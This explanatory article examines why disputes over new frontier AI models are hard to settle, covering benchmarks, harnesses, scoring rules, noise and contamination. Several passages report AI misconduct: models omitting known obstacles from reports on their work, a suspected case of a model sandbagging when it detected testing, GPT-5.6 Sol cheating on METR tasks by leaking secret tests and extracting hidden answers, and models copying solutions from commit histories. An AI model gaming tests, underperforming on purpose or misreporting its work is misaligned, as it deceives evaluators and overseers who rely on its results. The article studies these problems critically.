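# Why disputes over new frontier AI models are hard to settle, and how to assess a claimed jump in capability

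## What do people disagree about when a new frontier model is released?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose performance is at or near the best available when its developer releases it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make most frontier models and release new ones every few months. Each release comes with capability claims, which are statements that the model can do something, or does it better than earlier models by some amount. Some informed observers accept the claims and call the model a breakthrough, while others see the same model as evidence of a plateau, meaning that progress has slowed or stopped. These arguments have followed major releases since 2023, and they often continue after newer models have replaced the one that started them.

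OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. It is a convenient first case because reactions to it were unusually mixed and much of the evidence came out within ten days.

### The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra

Expectations were high because of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap". He also told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that equals people at most intellectual work), as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge wondered what miracle the model would have to perform in the real world to live up to its results on paper.

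The claims for the new version were narrower and mostly numerical. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at about a twentieth of the cost per task. It also beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points, and each task cost less than a third as much. OpenAI also said it believed GPT-6.2 Astra was the best model in the world for scientists. On the same day, it launched GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work.

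Results from outside the company were less clear. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and combines the results into an "Intelligence Index", gave Astra 62. Claude Fable 5.2 had just taken first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65, according to the trade news site PYMNTS. Astra and Fable tied on another combined score, from the research organisation Epoch AI.

One early user was Every, a media and software company with a team of 30, which gets new models before the public does and tries them on its own coding, writing and design work. It wrote that "no one on our team loved Astra 6.2", and nobody there who tried the model switched back to it. Every found it a step back for writing, competent but repetitive in design, and too quick to stop when asked to build a whole piece of software. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this in his newsletter, thezvi, on 27 November and said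 he had never seen Every be so negative about a frontier model. The reactions he collected himself were mostly negative too. He wrote that Astra had very high intelligence and very low wisdom: it solved extremely hard problems but had trouble working out what the user wanted.

Other users in the same collection were delighted. One had spent two months on a mathematics project with Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, and reported that Astra "carried" it to completion. Another said that Astra proved hard results that Opus could not. A third gave it very hard, logic-heavy problems and saw much faster progress than with Fable. Several engineers compromised by giving their instructions to a different model, which passed the difficult technical parts to Astra.

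### What a release consists of, and when the evidence arrives

The public usually first sees a new model through the developer's announcement, which is partly an advertisement and tends to centre on a table or graphs of benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. OpenAI took its headline figures on Agents' Last Exam from a measure that awards partial credit. On Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, a submission with one material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure, as IBTimes UK explained in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI reported that Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable on this benchmark. OpenAI also chose which benchmarks to show, and some of them, such as GDPval v2, are its own internal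 tests.

Reading any such table requires two more terms. Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much computation a model spends on a task before it answers. The day after GPT-6 Astra came out, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) published the model's drawings of a pelican riding a bicycle at five effort levels, from "low" to "max", with the price of each drawing and the number of tokens (the units of text that developers pay for) it used. A harness is the software around the model during a test or in use: the prompts, tools, memory and retries. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, has two harnesses. According to Willison, one of them preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with that harness and 70.3% with the standard one.

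On launch day OpenAI also published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's own report on a model's tests, capabilities and risks. This one covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, the models' ability to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's safeguards. System cards contain less flattering material than announcements but tend to get fewer readers. In this one, OpenAI disclosed that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. The card also includes findings from outside evaluators who had access before the launch, among them the UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular.

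Early testers and journalists publish next. Their reports are quick and concrete, and usually rest on a handful of tasks. In Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT's new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt*, a journalist asked for a website to organise her family's calendar, meals and chores, and got one she would actually use. Her result seems to conflict with Every's complaint that Astra stopped too soon on complete builds. Her prompt may partly explain the difference, because it told the model to ask no follow-up questions and to build the whole thing. In its guide for developers, OpenAI warns that Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, as Search Engine Journal noted in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*.

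Independent test results, such as those from Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and ARC Prize (the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3), appeared in Mowshowitz's round-up within the ten days. Slower evidence, such as a controlled study of whether people do better work with the model, takes months, and by then the model may no longer be current. GPT-6 Astra's successor arrived after eleven weeks, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page now labels the model as deprecated. So the public forms its first opinion from the least independent evidence, and often fewer people still use the model by the time the most careful studies are finished.

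### The questions inside "breakthrough or plateau"

People who argue over whether Astra was a breakthrough are often arguing about different questions. There are at least six, and answering one does little to settle the others.

One question is whether the new model scores higher than its predecessor, and Astra mostly does. Besides the gain on Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI reported gains of 9 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work at a computer terminal, and 6.2 on GDPval v2. Astra also scored higher in independent results, with 62 against 57 on the Artificial Analysis index and 70.3% against 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. If Astra is 5.5 points above Fable and 5.2 above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, then OpenAI's older model was already 0.3 points ahead of Fable on that test before the new release.

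It is harder to tell whether the underlying ability has improved. A score can rise because a model has become better at that particular test, and it can stay flat while the ability grows. In cybersecurity, for example, the AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, while Irregular's tests showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, his review of the system card, Mowshowitz interpreted the cyber results together as a moderate gain but acknowledged that they were hard to interpret.

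A third question is whether the gain is larger than earlier progress predicted for that date. Models improve all the time, so only a gain above the trend is surprising. If the best scores on the Artificial Analysis index had been rising by two points every eleven weeks, Astra's five-point gain would be a jump. The same gain would be a slowdown if the usual rate had been eight points. Single benchmarks are poorly suited to this comparison because they stop being informative once models reach the top scores. Researchers therefore use broader measures, and two are cited especially often.

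One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, on which Astra and Fable tied. Epoch AI gives each model a single score, estimated from results on many benchmarks with a statistical method called item response theory (online reference entry, *Epoch AI*). The method estimates test difficulty and model capability together, so two models can get comparable scores without taking exactly the same tests. Anthropic runs its own version with mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. OpenAI also has a version.

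The other measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person four hours. The model itself may finish or fail at such a task within minutes.

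There was little early evidence on whether Astra was on the trend or above it. OpenAI's version of the ECI had too few data points for Mowshowitz to tell. Astra's tie with Fable on Epoch's version doesn't help much either, because it compares two competitors from the same month and doesn't show how far either had moved from its predecessor. Anthropic had previously trailed OpenAI on that index, so the tie may be more informative about Fable than about Astra.

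People also disagree about how useful a model is, which depends on the work and on what else is available. Every judged Astra against models that its staff already liked. One of those had been GPT-6 Astra. In September, Every's Katie Parrott had written that it produced writing, consulting work and designs that the team wanted to keep, including a first draft of the review that a colleague thought she had written herself. A successor with higher benchmark scores and worse prose was a loss for that team, though prose hardly matters to someone stuck on a proof.

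People also consider price, which OpenAI stressed more than anything else. The new model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, and it needs fewer tokens. Mowshowitz noted that in most of OpenAI's graphs, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had similar best scores, but OpenAI's models reached any given score far more cheaply. Fable's lead on the Artificial Analysis index also depended on its most expensive setting; at the next setting down, it scored 62 as well. A business that runs a million tasks could reasonably call this the largest advance of the autumn. But one enthusiast who thought Astra was the smartest model he had ever used still did his routine coding in Opus 5.5, because Astra used up his $20 subscription too fast.

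People care most about the last question, what the release implies about future progress, but it is also the one on which a single model provides the least evidence. OpenAI determined that Astra met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, making it the first model at that level that the company had released to the public. One of the tests behind this decision measures whether a model can cut the time needed to train a small language model from scratch, and Mowshowitz called the improvement on that test a huge jump. Readers who think AI systems will soon do much of AI research will give that result more weight than complaints about writing style, while readers who expect progress to show up first in ordinary office work will give the complaints more weight.

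### Opposite verdicts that are both right

In the accounts above, an editor at Every says that Astra is a step backwards, and a mathematician who finished a two-month project with it says that it is a leap. Both are right, because she is judging its usefulness for writing, where it is worse than the model it replaced, and he is judging its usefulness for proofs. An analyst at Epoch could add that Astra has only caught up with Fable, and a finance director could add that the cost of a given result has fallen by more than half. All four statements could be true. Even one person can have a mixed view, as Mowshowitz did when he disliked the model as a product and found its progress on AI research alarming.

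Even a narrower term than "breakthrough", such as "writing", can mean different things to different people. Every found Astra a step back for writing, while the journalist Kelsey Piper called it the "runaway winner" on her writing tasks, in a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted on 26 November. She had given models the lead-up to a scene from an obscure detective novel and asked them to predict what came next, which is very different from drafting a newsletter. She did not state which version of Astra she meant.

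Some disagreements remain even when everyone is asking the same question, such as whether a new model's biological capability has improved. According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI's own tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, with a slight decline on some. Sequitur Research evaluated the new model itself and found large improvements, while SecureBio found mixed results. Mowshowitz guessed that Astra had detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability, but he offered this only as the best fit to confusing data. To find out why the results differed, one has to look at how each group ran its tests.

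## Why does the same model get different scores?

Two groups can run the same model on the same benchmark, report very different scores, and both be right. They may have used different harnesses, reasoning effort settings, numbers of attempts, or definitions of success. ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case because ARC Prize tested one model in two harnesses and published both sets of results.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

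ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment to learn what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. A model receives each frame as text and replies with an action.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games first. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a model loses credit if it takes more. So a score of 62.7% does not mean that a model finished 62.7% of the games. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

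In September 2026, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra two top scores on the same day, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Both come from the "Semi-Private" games, which ARC Prize does not publish. The full results, with the cost of each run, were as follows:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
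| xhigh | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The harnesses differ in what they keep from the model's earlier work. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and compresses long conversations, a step called compaction.

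Effort greatly affects scores with the Standard harness but hardly matters with the adapter. More effort didn't always help with the Standard harness, where Astra did better with no reasoning than at "low". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning switched off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. More effort usually costs more, but the "max" runs were the cheapest in both columns, probably because a model that understands a game needs fewer turns to finish it.

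The gap remained in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% with the adapter. The Standard run cost $24,200 and the adapter run $4,100, according to ARC Prize's results, which thezvi reprinted. Anyone who looked only at the adapter results would see that the score rose 0.1 points from GPT-6 Astra's and the cost fell by more than three quarters, but in the Standard harness the score rose 7.6 points and the cost hardly changed.

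### Which score measures the model?

The argument over this began in July, before GPT-6 Astra existed. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

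OpenAI argues that these settings are the normal ones. It trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The settings also contain no hints about the games. On this view, the official harness measured how well the model performs without its earlier reasoning, which few customers need to know.

ARC Prize wants every company's model tested through the same minimal interface, because otherwise comparing models partly means comparing their memory systems. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through that interface, deciding for itself what to write down. The Standard harness gives the model all the information it needs, and a person with a notepad could manage with the same information. The Decoder also reported a narrower dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface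 that lacked newer features. Even a "neutral" interface can suit some models better than others. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a set of posts from earlier in the year, announced a change to the organisation's standard prompt after it noticed that GPT and Gemini models responded to the prompt differently from the rest.

By September, ARC Prize had decided to report both scores because they measure different things. That seems right, since the Standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions and the adapter score is closer to what a customer gets. Neither is the model's "real" score, because a model always needs some software to pass it the game's frames.

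Comparisons can mislead when they combine scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra listed its 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to its announcement that Astra had run with OpenAI's own harness. The comparison was repeated without the footnote, and TNW acknowledged that its own launch coverage had repeated it. ARC Prize's summary list, *Results*, has a similar weakness. It gives a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model without the harness, so the column runs from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September.

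The jump is still very large after the comparison is corrected. With the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. The matching comparison for the adapter is less certain, because OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol comes from the public games, which ARC Prize designed to be easier. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on those games and 1.4% on the Semi-Private set. Sol would therefore probably have scored below 38.3% on the harder games, even with its memory intact.

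Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, and the choice of harness is a large part of it. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, so a low score is only weak evidence that a model cannot do something. The makers of Strands Agents, a software kit for running models, claim 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. Their claim deserves less weight than ARC Prize's results because it is about their own product. But if the result holds up on the same games, much of what people credited to GPT-6 Astra in September was already possible with a model from July.

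Elicitation can also go too far, so that the software or its developers solve part of the problem. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a route finder, then a module for combat and another to predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. But Astra wrote those programs itself, which is different from a human expert supplying them.

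A model's score can also differ between ordinary commercial products. MBABench 2.0 is a set of 101 tasks in which a model builds financial models in spreadsheets. Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* page lists Astra at 15.8% (16 tasks) in Codex and 7.9% (8 tasks) in ChatGPT, both OpenAI products. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, also scored 7.9%, so Astra's score is either twice as high as Fable's or the same, depending on which OpenAI product is used.

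### Attempts and scoring rules

A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each task and how many of them must succeed. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task and its attempts are independent, it will solve about 94% of the tasks when one success in four attempts is enough, but about 3% when all five attempts must succeed. OpenAI has reported results under both rules. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, it reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test with real spreadsheets and reports, it reported the share of questions that GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on all five attempts, which was 62.5% according to IBTimes UK.

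The right scoring rule depends on the use. An attacker looking for a way into a computer system loses little by failing three times, but an analyst who can't easily check a figure needs it to be right every time.

Results from several attempts also help show whether a model fails because it is unreliable or because some tasks are beyond its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had had the same 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. It must have failed the same tasks repeatedly, so its failures were mostly due to tasks beyond its ability and only partly due to unreliability. GPT-6 Astra had almost no tasks beyond its ability.

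Reporting the best of several runs is a less obvious way of allowing a model more attempts. OpenAI stated that the scores in its September table were "the maximum at any effort". For ARC-AGI-3, it therefore reported 99.9% at "high" rather than 98.6% at "max", a difference that may well be due to chance. If six runs have the same true score and vary only by chance, the best will on average be about 1.3 standard deviations above that score. This matters a good deal when two models are one point apart, but little when they are 50 points apart.

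Partial credit can change a score even more. Agents' Last Exam has a pass rate, which counts each task as passed or failed, and a partial-credit score, which OpenAI used for its headline claim. On an archived leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped fund the test, GPT-6 Astra has a pass rate of 34.2% and a partial-credit score of 59.3%.

Tables that combine results from several sources can mix pass rates with partial-credit scores. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam*, a third-party tracker, ranks a Google model at 75.8 and Gemini 4 Argon at 39.5. The first figure is a partial-credit average from Google's own harness, and the second is a pass rate from the benchmark's default harness. The tracker's notes record this difference, but its ranking doesn't adjust for it. The two measures can give very different figures for the same model. The notes list MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, a smaller model, with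 a pass rate of 29.6% in Claude Code and 27.0% in Codex, and a partial-credit score of 55.0%.

### OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Fable

OpenAI claimed a 5.5-point lead for GPT-6.2 Astra over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam by comparing the models at different effort settings. According to IBTimes UK, it used Astra's score at "xhigh" effort and Fable's at maximum effort.

Running Fable at its highest effort setting should raise its score, because models usually do better with more effort, but the gain is often only a few points and the cost is much higher. thezvi joked about how much Fable 5.2 costs "when you set it to max for no reason". At a lower setting, Fable would probably have trailed by more and cost much less, so "5.5 points better at 5% of the cost" describes one particular pair of settings.

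A cost-matched comparison avoids the problem. The tester runs each model at several effort levels, plots score against cost, and compares the scores at equal cost or the costs at equal score. OpenAI's graphs at the November launch allowed this, but its headline figures did not. Its July announcement of GPT-5.6 Sol gave two data points for such a comparison. OpenAI put Sol 13.1 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, and still 11.4 points ahead at medium effort, for roughly a quarter of the estimated cost. Matching costs has limits, since list prices reflect business decisions as well as computation, and a research laboratory with a large budget may care only about the best attainable score.

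A rival's score can also change between reports. In the July figures, Sol scored 53.6 and led Fable 5 by 13.1 points, which puts Fable 5 at 40.5. In OpenAI's September table, Sol still had 53.6 but Fable 5 had 48.7, so the lead had shrunk to 4.9 points. A different effort setting or a new version of the test could explain the change. Developers know their own models best and have the most reason to get good results from them, so their figures for competitors are worth checking. But OpenAI sometimes applies competitors' own adjustments. For BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, it used Claude scores that included three modifications from Anthropic's system card.

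In the November comparison, Astra's score also covered more tasks than Fable's. Astra was scored on all 122 and Fable on 113, because the benchmark's leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Safety rules can trigger fallbacks. In a health test in September, OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 wherever Anthropic's system blocked Fable 5.1 from answering. It is reasonable not to credit Fable with another model's work, but if the nine excluded tasks were unusually hard or easy, removing them changes only Fable's average.

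If OpenAI's September score of 59.3 for GPT-6 Astra is also the starting point for the November claims, then GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 64.5 and Fable 5.2 about 59.0. Full marks on all nine missing tasks would have raised Fable to about 62.0, still 2.5 points behind, while zeros on all nine would have left it almost 10 points behind. So excluding those tasks cannot have created Astra's lead, but the lead could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice what OpenAI reported.

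Whether it is fairer to score a refusal as zero or leave the task out depends on the purpose. A customer whose task Fable refuses would count it as zero, because the work wasn't done. A researcher who wants to know what Fable can do would leave the task out for both Fable and Astra.

### How cheating changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR, which measures time horizons, could not settle on an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model kept cheating on METR's usual set of software tasks. Its cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested in the same harness (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

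METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

These estimates come from the same runs, and each rests on an assumption. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that honest attempts would have failed, while counting them as successes assumes that honest attempts would have worked, and nobody observed either outcome. Leaving the attempts out isn't neutral either, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a long horizon.

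METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Others could still pick the number they preferred. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

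METR's usual rule makes sense for someone who wants to delegate work, because a program that only appears to pass its tests is useless. It is less cautious for someone worried about what the model could do if it tried. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the result may again come from the harness.

### How much of a difference is noise?

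The tasks in a benchmark are only a sample of those it could have contained. Even when two models run under identical conditions, a slightly different selection of tasks would have given slightly different scores.

Suppose an old model solves 70 of 100 tasks and a new one solves 76. The standard error of a success rate, which is the typical size of its random error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of tasks. That gives 4.6 percentage points for the old model and 4.3 for the new one. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 6.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed 6-point difference, from about −6 to +18 points, so the new model could be much better or somewhat worse.

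But the errors are usually not independent, because both models take the same test. If the sample happens to contain many easy tasks, both scores rise and the difference barely changes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller of Anthropic, therefore recommends comparing models task by task, which statisticians call a paired analysis.

In the example, suppose both models solve the same 65 tasks and fail the same 19. The new model alone solves 11 and the old one alone solves 5. Only those 16 tasks give evidence about which model is better. The standard error of the difference is now √((0.16 − 0.06²)/100), or about 4.0 points, and the interval shrinks to between −2 and +14 points, which still includes zero. If the new model had solved everything the old one solved plus six more tasks, the standard error would be 2.4 points and the interval would run from about 1 to 11. The scores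 are 70% and 76% in every version of the example, so a reader who sees only the totals cannot tell which interval applies.

Pairing also lets testers use fewer tasks. With the 11-to-5 pattern, a six-point difference would be statistically distinguishable from zero at about 170 tasks, compared with roughly 420 without pairing. Miller also advised testers to run each task several times, to average out the model's inconsistency, and to account for related tasks, because twenty questions about one document carry less information than twenty questions about twenty documents. The levels of a single ARC-AGI-3 game are related in the same way.

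Reporting of uncertainty has been uneven since then. METR publishes confidence intervals with its estimates, even when the intervals are very wide. OpenAI's September launch table has none, although some of the scores it compares differ by less than a percentage point. On one version of the coding test FrontierCode, for example, OpenAI reported 64.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 64.9% for Claude Fable 5. These intervals also cover only random variation from sampling, so they would not have reflected the 37-point difference between the scores from ARC Prize's two harnesses.

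With 122 tasks, a 34% pass rate on Agents' Last Exam has a standard error of about four points. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by exactly four points on the archived leaderboard, so that ranking could easily be chance. OpenAI's 5.5-point lead over Fable is harder to judge because partial credit usually varies less from task to task than pass-or-fail scores. Anyone could calculate the confidence interval for that lead in a few minutes from the results for each of the 113 tasks that both scores include, but not from the two averages alone.

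## How can a score rise without the ability it is meant to measure?

Identical test conditions make a comparison fair, but the test may not measure the ability it is named for. How well it does so is called its construct validity. A coding benchmark has high construct validity if the models that score best on it are also the best at coding. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 53.4% of 445 benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity.

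A score can rise even when the model is no more capable. The model may have seen the answers, the grading may be wrong, or the developer may have submitted the variant that happened to score highest or trained the model specifically to do well on the test.

### Leaked answers

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, and it can happen without dishonesty. Developers train models on text and code from much of the public internet, which includes many benchmarks. Benchmark makers publish their questions so that others can run the test, and papers and forum posts then repeat them. Developers often filter out passages that share long strings of words with a known test, but a paraphrase can get through.

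Outsiders can rarely search the training data, but they can write a new test that is as similar as possible to the old one and see whether scores drop. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. The researchers matched them to the originals for the number of steps and the size of the answers, and kept them private.

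A lower score on new problems points to contamination only if they are no harder than the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two early language models that had not been trained on GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

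Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families dropped, but the frontier models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so even the affected models were not simply reciting memorized answers.

Frontier models may have avoided a drop in score because their developers filtered the data better, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. If they are right, contamination matters most on tests at the limit of a model's ability. A model that can solve 95% of the problems unaided gains at most five percentage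 points from having seen the answers. The good result for frontier models on school arithmetic is therefore weak evidence about harder tests, where a model can recall answers it could not work out.

The newest evidence points to a worse problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet trained to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. Some of the models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a misspelling of "example" in one of them. Programming skill can't explain the misspelling, which shows that the model had seen that problem before.

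The study then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks and counted every recited item as wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | Original average | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

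ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the adjusted averages are not estimates of ability. Its HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.7%, and it could surely have solved some of those problems without having seen them. Its average without contamination would probably be between the two columns. A model that recites nothing may still be contaminated, because the study counted only word-for-word copies of a complete question and answer.

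Finished models also show signs of leaks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades a model's work with tests the model cannot see. In a 2026 report, Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stated rules from those hidden tests in 23% of its attempts, as if they were part of its instructions. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model still followed the old rule. The model could have guessed a correct rule by luck, but it is unlikely to have guessed one that contradicted its instructions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated part of this work and found signs of hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge did the counting, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

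Leading American models have also memorized test material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question three models about a well-known coding benchmark, with up to 15 turns per problem. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 also reproduced a fix. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested newer models from the same three companies. It asked them to reconstruct parts of multiple-choice questions that they should not have been able to infer, and they succeeded much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions.

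### Faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in OpenAI's study, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check it. OpenAI became suspicious because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. An observer could have taken this slowdown for a plateau in coding ability.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that required something the task never mentioned. In one case, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, so a model that fixes the bug but gives its function another name fails.

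Faults like this hide ability. The faulty problems make up 82 of the 500, or about 16%, so a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge might have got stuck near 84%. The best models were already at 81%, and their scores would have levelled off even if their coding had kept improving. (The 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 problems, which OpenAI did not audit.)

The same faults can raise a score for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify, and the model's reasoning shows it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month gain, although earlier models may have solved some of them too. Once models can solve the sound problems, memorizing the project is one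 of the few ways left to raise the score.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that most top models had scored over 70% on the old benchmark and did far worse on the new one. But within eight months, the best score on the new benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited this benchmark too and published the results in July as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

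Some of these tasks had the opposite fault, with tests that checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of its passes came from broken ones. Some of that work may have been correct anyway. Other passes may have come from copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

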